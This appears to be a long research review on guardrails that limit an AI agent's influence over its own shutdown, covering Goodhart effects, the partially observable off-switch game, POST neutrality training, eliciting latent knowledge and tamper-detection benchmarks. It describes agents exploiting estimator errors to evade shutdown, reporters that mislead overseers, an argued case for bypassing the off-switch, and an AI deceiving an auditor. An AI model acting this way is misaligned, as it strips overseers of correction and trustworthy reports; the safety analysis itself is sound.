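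A guardrail faces the same effect when its estimates are noisy. Suppose an action truly lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.02, and the estimator's error has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the guardrail accepts estimates below 0.01, one such action has a 16% chance of passing. If the agent proposes ten of them and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes. The agent needs no special knowledge for this. Accepting anything below a threshold instead of picking the lowest estimate doesn't prevent the problem. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) points out that people who accept any option that looks good enough still get more disappointment than pleasant surprise.

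Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst moves each estimate towards what seemed plausible beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. This corrects for lucky errors but doesn't help with the 1,000 actions, because 0.005 is already the Bayesian estimate. It uses everything the estimator knows about the actions and leaves out only the fact that a better-informed agent picked this one.

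Goodhart's law comes closer to the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern in the data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For the 1,000 actions, the pattern is that actions of this kind rarely affect shutdown. It holds as long as agents choose among them for reasons unrelated to shutdown, but it fails once an agent uses the guardrail's tolerance of the whole group to get the influential ones approved.

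*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It identifies the regressional mechanism with the optimizer's curse and describes it as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian estimates remove the predictable disappointment. An agent that picks from the 50 fits the adversarial mechanism better, because someone with different aims is putting pressure on the measure.

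How much harm the pressure does depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error (the gap between measure and goal) follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as someone pushes the measure up. If large errors are much more common, as under a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, so that pushing it further does harm. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and finds that this doesn't change the nature of the effect when large values of both are rare.

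Neither paper is about shutdown, but errors in influence estimates are plausibly of the worse kind. Most actions hardly affect shutdown, so most errors are tiny, but a few are much larger. The estimate is off by 0.005 for 950 of the 1,000 actions and by 0.095 for the other 50. Measuring influence as a change in probability limits how large the errors can get, because that change can't exceed 1, but a change in log-odds has no limit.

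### Blocking what the agent knows to be harmless

The gap also produces the opposite error, in which the guardrail blocks harmless actions. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 actions were influential instead of 50. The estimate for each would then be 0.015, and the guardrail would block them all, including the 850 that do no harm. The agent may know which 850 those are. If each would save the staff an hour of work, the company loses that hour every time the agent proposes one. The agent can't solve this by saying that an action is harmless, because an agent that wanted influence would say the same about the other 150.

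Adjusting the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. In the original example, a threshold of 0.004 stops the 50 influential actions but also the 950 harmless ones. A cautious Bayesian estimator leads to the same result if it gives significant weight to the theory that the proposed action is one of the 50.

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting overcaution in their Bayesian guardrail by having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. This should work for routine actions, but it seems less promising for actions that no mentor would have thought of. Such actions are a large part of the reason to use an agent that knows more than its overseers.

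### A game in which both sides have secrets

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that is unsure what a human wants has a reason to let her decide. The model assumes that she knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption, so the AI and the human each see part of the situation. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who then lets it act or switches it off. Both want the same outcome.

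In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained some code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
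|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan has an average payoff of 1. The best plan, with an average payoff of 1.75, is for the AI to run old-version code without asking and wait only when it has new-version code. So even an AI that wants exactly what the person wants, and faces a perfectly rational person, should sometimes bypass the off-switch.

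A limit on shutdown influence would forbid that plan. When the AI has old-version code, the person switches it off half the time if it waits and never if it runs the code at once. Running the code at once therefore has an influence of −0.5 relative to waiting. The agent here means well and knows something useful, so a guardrail that enforced waiting would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

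Letting the AI tell the person which code it has would be better than either plan. She could then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits for the human. This works even if the human doesn't know the whole truth, as long as she knows at least as much as the AI. If instead the AI knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal plan in which it never waits.

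Between these extremes, narrowing the gap between what the AI knows and what the person knows can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the AI always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Her extra knowledge lets her make a good decision about the other type of code, but only if the AI asks her about that type alone. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send more messages. In one constructed case, allowing a single additional message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

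The game has one round, the AI and the human share a payoff, and asking the human doesn't reduce it. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that this payoff may leave out things the human cares about, which could include keeping control. They also don't know how often their counterintuitive examples would arise in practice. The shared payoff is the largest difference from the problem of measuring influence, because an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to send false messages, which an AI with the human's goals lacks.

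### Treating the choice as evidence

In the file-deletion game, the AI waits only when it has new-version code, so the person learns from its question which code it has. An estimator could likewise treat the agent's proposal as evidence about the action.

Let q be the probability that the agent seeks influence over its shutdown, and suppose that otherwise it picks at random. For the 1,000 actions with 50 influential ones,

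expected influence = q × 0.10 + (1 − q) × 0.005

This stays under 0.01 only if q is below about 0.053. Above that, the guardrail blocks all 1,000 actions because it can't tell them apart. If an agent that doesn't seek influence actively avoids it instead of picking actions at random, the second term disappears and the limit on q rises to 0.10.

Rarer but larger influences demand more trust in the agent, as long as a shutdown is likely enough for such large falls to be possible:

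| Share of actions with influence | Influence of each | Estimate for a random pick | Largest q that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |

In the bottom row, the group appears safest when the estimator ignores the agent's choice, but an influence-seeking agent would have 1,000 times the estimated influence.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects the average. Owners of good cars find the price too low and stop selling, which lowers the average and then the price, until few good cars are left. Something similar could happen to a guardrail. Suppose q is 0.04, so the 1,000 actions pass. If half of the agents that don't seek influence find a more transparent way to do the work and stop proposing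 these actions, influence-seekers make up 0.04 / 0.52, or nearly 0.08, of the agents that still propose them. The guardrail then blocks the remaining actions.

Nobody knows q for a real agent. The highest rate of noncompliance that Biyani and colleagues found on any benchmark was 11.7%. If q were that high, the expected influence would be 0.016, well above the threshold. But q also includes attempts to keep the overseers from ever asking for a shutdown, which the tests didn't measure.

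Averaging over q also hides how the risk is distributed. With q at 0.04, the expected influence is 0.0088 and the guardrail approves. But an agent's aims don't change at random from one action to the next, so there is a 4% chance that this agent seeks influence and that every action it picks from the group has an influence of 0.10. Checking afterwards would help if someone could identify the influential actions. An influence-seeker always picks such an action and a random chooser does so one time in 20, so one confirmed case would raise q from 0.04 to 0.45. A patient agent could keep q low by mostly picking harmless actions, though it would gain influence more slowly.

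Ignoring the choice is still worse, despite these difficulties. Garber and colleagues also study a human who doesn't consider why the AI is asking. Giving her better information can lower the payoff, so even an AI that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Removing the motive

A low q would make the estimator's job much easier, and designers could try to produce one through training. Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent that earns money for its user prefers a short run that earns more to a short run that earns less, and likewise for long runs. But it has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much either earns. It picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within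 that length.

An agent that tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. But outside simple test environments, an agent rarely gets to choose how long it runs before shutdown, and its actions only shift the odds. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, a POST agent never gives anything up to shift those odds, which he calls neutrality. Under stronger conditions, it maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at any moment. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if she were certain she couldn't change her chance of dying at each moment.

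Their training method gives an agent less reward for repeating a length. In a small grid where the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown, the reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, i is the number of the current round, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9, and a short run would multiply it by 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random every time.

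The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether this still holds when a model can give up some of its score to influence the shutdown. In one of 500 test prompts, a language model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It faces a 60% chance of an early shutdown, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, when the draft would score 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but doing so lowers the score by one point in either case. Influencing the shutdown raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it. A neutral model wouldn't, because it would lose a point whether the shutdown came early or late.

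Training on simpler choices without probabilities reduced the average probability of choosing influence from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which influence was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 in Qwen and from 0.53 to 0.00 in Llama. How a company runs the model therefore matters, because a trained model that always takes its most likely option would almost never choose influence, while a trained Qwen model that samples from its probabilities would still choose it about 30% of the time. In an earlier experiment, where the prompts explicitly mentioned influencing a human overseer, training cut the rate of choosing influence from 91% to 47% in a smaller Llama model.

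These are good results for small models, and they support Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. But the prompts stated the odds and what the agent would give up by influencing shutdown. A deployed agent would have to work out for itself that an action affects its shutdown, and the tests don't cover that. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for both shutdown times.

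Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that a longer run would let it do more good. In a grid where pressing a button gives access to more coins, it presses the button only half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the designers add coins behind the button. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't reflect this loss, because they measure usefulness relative to the run length the agent chose.

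An outside estimate would still be useful if the agent were neutral, because a neutral agent doesn't avoid influence, and useful actions can also be influential. In the example of the 1,000 actions, neutrality removes the attraction of the 50 influential ones, so the estimate of 0.005 is right on average again if the agent's choice has nothing to do with influence. But suppose the fastest ways to finish a job tend to skip the step that reports faults, so that 10 of the 20 most useful actions are among the influential 50. An agent that picks at random from those 20 has an expected influence of 0.05, ten times the estimate, even though it has no interest in staying on. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only off-button. He sensibly recommends having several independent ways to shut an agent down,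 but an estimator that detected the plan would be useful too.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly with a 0.01 chance of early shutdown, or steal $2 with a 0.99 chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 whichever it chose. A neutral agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. An outside estimator would flag the theft beforehand, because stealing raises the chance of early shutdown by 0.98.

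So the two methods complement each other. An estimator can tolerate a small q, but it can't make q small. Training for neutrality might do that. The estimator could then handle the side effects, where its errors are more likely to be ordinary mistakes than ones the agent has selected.

### Giving the estimator the agent's knowledge

The most direct solution is to give the estimator as much knowledge about shutdown as the agent has, which need not be complete. If the estimator could recognise all 50 influential actions, it would estimate 0.10 for each of them and zero for the rest, and it would make neither kind of error.

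Closing most of the knowledge gap may not reduce the agent's influence. Suppose new logs let the estimator recognise and block 40 of the 50 influential actions. Its estimate for each of the remaining 960 actions falls to about 0.001. If the agent can still identify the other ten influential actions, it picks one of them, and its true influence is 0.10 as before, now 96 times the estimate. The largest q the guardrail could tolerate rises only from 0.053 to 0.09.

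Partial knowledge helps the estimator more when the agent has few options at a time. If 20 actions are drawn at random from the original 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one is influential. After the improvement, there is a 19% chance that at least one influential action among them would pass. Restricting what an agent can do therefore helps the estimator, though it also makes the agent less useful.

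Even with the right evidence and concepts, a learned estimator only approximates the ideal posterior, and an agent that trains against it may learn its errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how designers can ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator", since neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. If training rewards approved actions, the agent could learn such loopholes by trial and error without understanding why they work. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on using his predictor as a guardrail, Bengio (2025) said that designers will ultimately also have to build the agents so that they don't exploit the guardrail.

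The overseers can share logs, give the estimator more computing time and limit how often an agent may resubmit an action, but these measures don't give the estimator a concept that only the agent has. The agent could supply it if somebody asked which of the 1,000 actions would affect its shutdown and training had taught it to answer truthfully. Getting an AI to answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

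## Can the agent be trained to tell the estimator what it knows?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem of the same name, or ELK. In this paper, knowledge is latent if a model uses it but its ordinary output doesn't reveal it.

### The vault and its two reporters

In the SmartVault example, an AI operates a building that protects a diamond, because the machinery is too complicated for people to operate. The AI uses a model, the predictor, that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they like.

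Some sequences lead to good footage but a bad outcome. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, which it can only do by somehow representing the screen. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every camera, and the owners would be in an arms race with their own security system.

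"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor by adding a second part to it, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly in situations they can't follow.

Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One is the direct translator, which looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching description, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The other reporter works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.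 Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator, and more recent work calls it an evaluation simulator. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. When a screen in front of the camera hides a theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

The simulator has learned to give the answers that its trainers would mark as correct, because those are the answers they rewarded. It doesn't have to be plotting anything, and it may have no goals and nothing to gain from the theft.

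### Two attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a world where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a strategy, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

One proposal is to collect better labels. An operator who understands the vault tries to fool colleagues who are watching, then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The watchers think of 12, 17 and 90, see no sign that anyone has used them, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the watchers gives the same wrong answer, and training penalises it.

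The counterexample is a reporter that gets every training case right by imitating a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. If the AI later finds an attack that depends on physics no human knows, this reporter will still report that the diamond is safe. The trainers have improved the simulator without making it honest. Overseers could run the same exercise by hiding alerts from one another and recording who missed them, but the labels would cover only the tricks people can think of.

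Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. This might favour a translator, which only has to locate certain facts inside the predictor, over a simulator, which has to model how people reason about everything they see.

Whether the penalty selects the translator depends on how big the predictor is. As the predictor grows, the simulator stays the same size, because people still reason in the same way. The translator may need more and more steps to compute how many people are in a room, for example from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to solid objects. Past some point the translator is more complicated than the simulator, so the penalty selects the simulator.

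Christiano and colleagues work through a toy version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The people in this world think in terms of objects that move and collide, while the predictor tracks cells. To recognise an object, the translator must store its whole pattern of cells. For large enough objects, storing the pattern can take more space than storing all of the people's rules about how objects behave.

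*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalties for slow answers and for answers that are inconsistent across situations. These look somewhat more promising, but the paper gives possible counterexamples to them too. It argues that trainers will have to use something beyond the reporter's behaviour, since good and bad reporters can behave identically in training. Christiano still put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at about 50%.

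### From the diamond to the off-switch

Applying ELK to shutdown influence is an inference, since neither Christiano and colleagues nor the later theorems deal with it. The predictor corresponds to the agent's model of the company, the camera to the logs and alerts, and the diamond to the overseers' real chance of noticing a fault and acting on it.

The estimator asks the agent how moving the alerts would change the chance that the overseers shut it down. An honest agent answers that the chance would fall from 0.10 to 0.02. An evaluation simulator answers that it would fall only to 0.098, because that is what the overseers would conclude from their records. The estimator already had that figure, so the guardrail approves the move as before.

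The two answers are easy to confuse because both are about the overseers. To be honest about shutdown, the agent must predict what the overseers will do, whereas the simulator predicts what they would say they will do, given what they know. The difference matters when the overseers are wrong about their own behavior, for instance because they all wrongly assume that everyone reads the new dashboard.

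The next review will show everyone whether the overseers shut the agent down, but not how much a particular action influenced that decision. Influence compares two actions, and only one of them ever happens. If the agent moves the alerts and survives the review, nobody sees how the review would have gone if it had left them alone. Overseers can measure an average over many teams, but the estimator already got 0.098 from such an average.

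Telling a predictor what to assume doesn't avoid the problem either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can tell such a model to assume that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the vault contains one. An estimator could likewise use the model to predict what would follow if the log recorded a visit from the strictest reviewer, but it couldn't directly make the model assume that she had read the alerts.

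ELK in its original form is also narrow. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers to plain questions about the world, such as whether a camera works, and they don't expect their methods to expose subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips chooses a ten-second advert. Five years later, a viewer decides to devote her time to making paperclips, and nothing has looked wrong at any point.

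Their tentative remedy is to compare many possible versions of the viewer, each of whom saw a different advert that looked equally harmless beforehand. If one version wants to make paperclips and nearly all the others think that is a poor use of their time, her advert probably changed her mind in a way she wouldn't have wanted, even if nobody can explain how. A limit on shutdown influence likewise compares outcomes, so nobody has to classify a message as manipulative. However, comparing outcomes this way requires the agent to answer honestly about situations that never occur, which may be harder than narrow ELK.

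### Truthful and honest answers

The 2021 report doesn't formally define what a model knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition and uses it to prove what training can and can't guarantee. The paper describes the world with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the agent's answer and its reward.

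A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to its value when they decide, and latent if they don't. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, which its developers also see. Sunshine affects the measurements but doesn't appear in the reports, so it is latent for the developers, and they can't make the reward depend on it directly. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for the people who ask the questions. The operators of a drone may receive every point from its laser scanner and still be unable to read the data, so the shape of an obstacle is latent for them even though they have the same measurements as the drone. An estimator that has the agent's logs but can't interpret them is in the same position.

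Let Y be the variable in the question and D the agent's answer. Friedl and colleagues define two properties:

truthful: D = Y

honest: D is the value of Y that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes

A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player was offside and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes they took bribes and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his call is wrong because he had a bad model of the world.

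Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. Suppose anyone with a correct model could work out the value of Y from the agent's observations. Then, above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof builds on an earlier result that any agent performing almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learned an almost correct causal model of it. The correct model gives the true value a probability of 1, so a model close enough to it gives that value a probability above 0.5, which makes it the agent's best guess.

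The access logs may be enough to tell whether the strictest reviewer opens the new dashboard, so the theorem could apply to that question. They aren't enough to tell what the overseers will decide at the next review. Rewarding true answers about that decision would still encourage honesty, because the agent's best guess is the answer most likely to be true. But trainers can only reward answers they believe are true.

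### When the overseers' labels contain mistakes

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator (whoever scores the answers) makes a *learnable* mistake anywhere in training, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict it, so that its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose the overseers want to train the agent to say whether the strictest reviewer opens various dashboards. The reviewers share one account, and the overseers label a dashboard "yes" whenever that account has visited it. In 60 of 1,000 cases, the account visited only when she wasn't working, and the agent can tell. An honest reporter would match 940 of the labels, while a simulator, which predicts what the overseers will write, would match all 1,000, so training favors the simulator.

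The proof relies on the agent being rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict. An optimal agent therefore gives the answer it expects the evaluator to endorse. By the reasoning in Theorem 4.1, an agent that capable also has an accurate model of the world, so when the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives an answer it does not believe.

Random mistakes needn't do this damage. If the 60 wrong labels came from unpredictable typing errors, the agent's best guess at each label would be the true answer, and an honest reporter would do as well as any other.

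Christiano and colleagues noticed that errors favour the simulator, but they were fairly optimistic about dealing with them. Trainers could penalise an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative, use a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that most affect what the reporter learns. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they thought training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But with a shared account, the overseers' errors would be far more common than that, and all in the same direction.

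Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 assume that the agent's answer affects its reward only directly, not by changing anything else the reward depends on. This assumption is reasonable for a quiz about old records. It fails if overseers score the agent by live reviews, because the answer helps determine whether the guardrail allows the action, and the action can change the review.

### When every label is right

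Perfect labels don't solve the problem either. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some situation outside it. If training doesn't favor one agent over another that performs equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Here is a small example for the question "Does the strictest reviewer open the new dashboard?", with all labels based on the access log.

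| Situation | Truth | Overseers' conclusion | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: separate accounts, she visits daily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: separate accounts, she never visits | No | No | No | No |
| Training: shared account, no visits at all | No | No | No | No |
| Deployment: shared account, daily visits, never in her working hours | No | Yes | No | Yes |

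In the training rows, rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the overseers would favour the same behaviour. An agent that has learned to seek agreement therefore looks as good as one that has learned to tell the truth, and no amount of further training on cases like these would distinguish them. In the last row, the two agents give opposite answers. Friedl and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

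Once somebody notices that the visits never fall in her working hours, overseers could add the last case to the training data. The simulator would then have to imitate overseers who check the times. But the theorem still applies to any situation that would fool these more careful overseers. The thorough simulator in the vault example likewise caught all 100 weaknesses but missed the unknown physics.

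### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 shows that training *may* produce a simulator. Much of this is already in the premise that training might output any agent that does well on the training cases, since a simulator does well on them. The theorem adds that this holds even with flawless feedback, but it doesn't give a probability. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a method that in fact always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent until someone had grounds for ruling out the other agents.

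Overseers might settle for good odds, and how good these must be depends on the estimator. The cautious estimator in the earlier dashboard example gave a probability of 0.05 to the theory that the strictest reviewer never opens the dashboard, and blocked the move because of it. Now suppose a reporter tells the estimator that she does open it. Let r be the probability that the reporter is a simulator, which would say this whether or not it was true. An honest reporter with the agent's knowledge would say it only if it was true. After hearing the answer, the estimator should give the worrying theory a probability of

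0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95)

If r is 0.5, the theory's probability is 0.026. The estimator considers only theories with a probability of at least α, so with α at 0.04 it now drops this one and approves the move. It would still block the move only if r were at least 0.79. With α at 0.005, roughly the level required for a 95% guarantee, it would block the move if r were above about 0.10.

Adding a reporter can therefore make the guardrail less safe if the estimator relies too heavily on the reporter. A perfect training record is no reason to lower r relative to the honest alternative, because both kinds of reporter would have one.

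Trainers can try to make the agent more likely to tell the estimator what it knows. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then ask for answers suited to a better evaluator than any it has met. In a small test on sums, where the reward favoured agreeing with the user, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers instead of 47.9%, though three of the nine runs failed to overcome the habit of agreeing. An agent could still learn the wrong idea of an ideal evaluator, such as one who reads the same logs more carefully.

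Bengio and colleagues have a different answer for their disinterested predictor. Its training data distinguish plain facts from people's claims, so they expect a question phrased as a fact to draw out what the predictor believes rather than what a person would say. Friedl and colleagues maintain that their results also cover predictors without goals. The disagreement seems to be about whether training on verified facts teaches a predictor what is true or only what its trainers would accept as verified.

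### What an honest answer would contain

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as a single best guess, so even a perfectly honest agent might not reveal its influence. If the estimator asks whether the overseers will shut the agent down at the next review, the best guess is "no" whether the chance is 0.10 or 0.02. Comparing the two answers would show no influence.

Their theorems also cover only questions about the value of a variable. They leave questions about cause and effect, which include influence, to future work. The estimator could avoid both difficulties by asking about ordinary facts, such as who opens which dashboard, and calculating the influence from the answers. But someone would first have to identify the relevant facts, and might overlook the dashboards.

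Asking the agent for the two probabilities directly would be more natural, but would need a different definition of honesty. Scoring rules for forecasters can reward honest probabilities when somebody later observes the outcome. ELK requires more, because the agent has to stay honest in deployment, where it may get no reward for its answer. An agent trained on the overseers' own probabilities could learn to repeat their 0.098 as easily as their "yes".

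### When the agent doesn't think in the overseers' terms

All of this assumes that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables and give them the same names. If so, the question about the strictest reviewer refers to one variable, and the honest answer is the value the agent finds most probable.

A real agent may have no such variable. It might predict shutdowns from learned quantities that mix layout, timing and wording, none of which corresponds to a reviewer noticing an alert. The definition of honesty then doesn't apply, because it refers to the most probable value of a variable that the agent doesn't have. Friedl and colleagues wonder what answering honestly would mean in such a case.

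Somebody would first have to find out which combination of the agent's quantities corresponds to "she noticed the alert". Christiano and colleagues call this task ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. The evaluation simulator can skip this task because it needs only the records and a model of how the overseers reason. So if the two are equally accurate in training, a mismatch between the agent's ontology and the overseers' can make the simulator simpler than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification was 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

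They do think that some answers would be plainly right or wrong even when the AI's concepts don't match ours. For example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields and have no concept of a chair. If someone asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago, and nothing has happened to the chair, the right answer is yes. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, it is wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened.

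A similar test would be useful for shutdown. Suppose the overseers let an agent continue after reading its monthly report. They might have done so because the month went well, or because the report's wording kept them from noticing a fault. The records could look the same in both cases. The overseers wouldn't need to understand how the wording worked, as long as the agent told them that a good month wasn't the reason they let it continue. But if the wording's effect can only be explained with concepts they lack, this could be the kind of subtle manipulation that narrow ELK doesn't cover.

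### Looking inside the model

The theorems don't rule out methods that examine how a model arrives at its answers. The honest reporter and the simulator agree on every training case, but they compute their answers differently. The honest reporter uses what the agent has worked out about the strictest reviewer's hours, while the simulator uses what the overseers would conclude from the log. A training method that could detect this difference could favor one over the other.

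The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved in this direction soon after the original report. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) returns to the vault and aims to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras to make it appear to stay. The predicted footage can be the same in both cases, so the difference has to lie in what produces the footage.

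Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and describes its present plan in *Returning to ARC*. The researchers want to explain, step by step, why a neural network behaves as it does in training, and then use the explanation to predict where that behaviour will break down. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes someone is training it. The plan requires that such explanations exist, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding one isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

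## How well do methods for recovering a model's hidden knowledge work in experiments?

Friedl and colleagues proved that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest agent, but a method that usually recovers what a model knows could still help an estimator. To test such a method, experimenters need a model that has some information and whose answers they have reason to distrust. They also need their own way of knowing the truth. They usually build the information into the model themselves.

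### Alice and Bob

For an early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model marks 21 + 34 = 65 as true for Bob and false for Alice.

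They then used probes to look for the right answer inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Overseers who could check only the easy cases would be in a similar position.

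The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method averaged 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between probes trained to copy Bob's mistakes (0.53) and probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's cases (0.87).

The truth and the model's output are the same in Alice's cases, so a probe trained on them could learn to read either. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. The middle-layer result is encouraging because the probes' training didn't force them to track the truth. But the models learned Alice's right answers and Bob's mistakes in the same training, which may have kept the truth unusually easy to find.

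### Real and faked success

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies how to tell real success from faked readings when several measurements all indicate success. One of its four datasets represents the vault and its diamond in short Python programs. A robber and a protector act on the vault, and three measurements check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In one faked success, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock still in the vault passes the hardness check, and altered code supplies the other two readings.

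Another dataset consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI makes the money, and in others it plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a fake bank website. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

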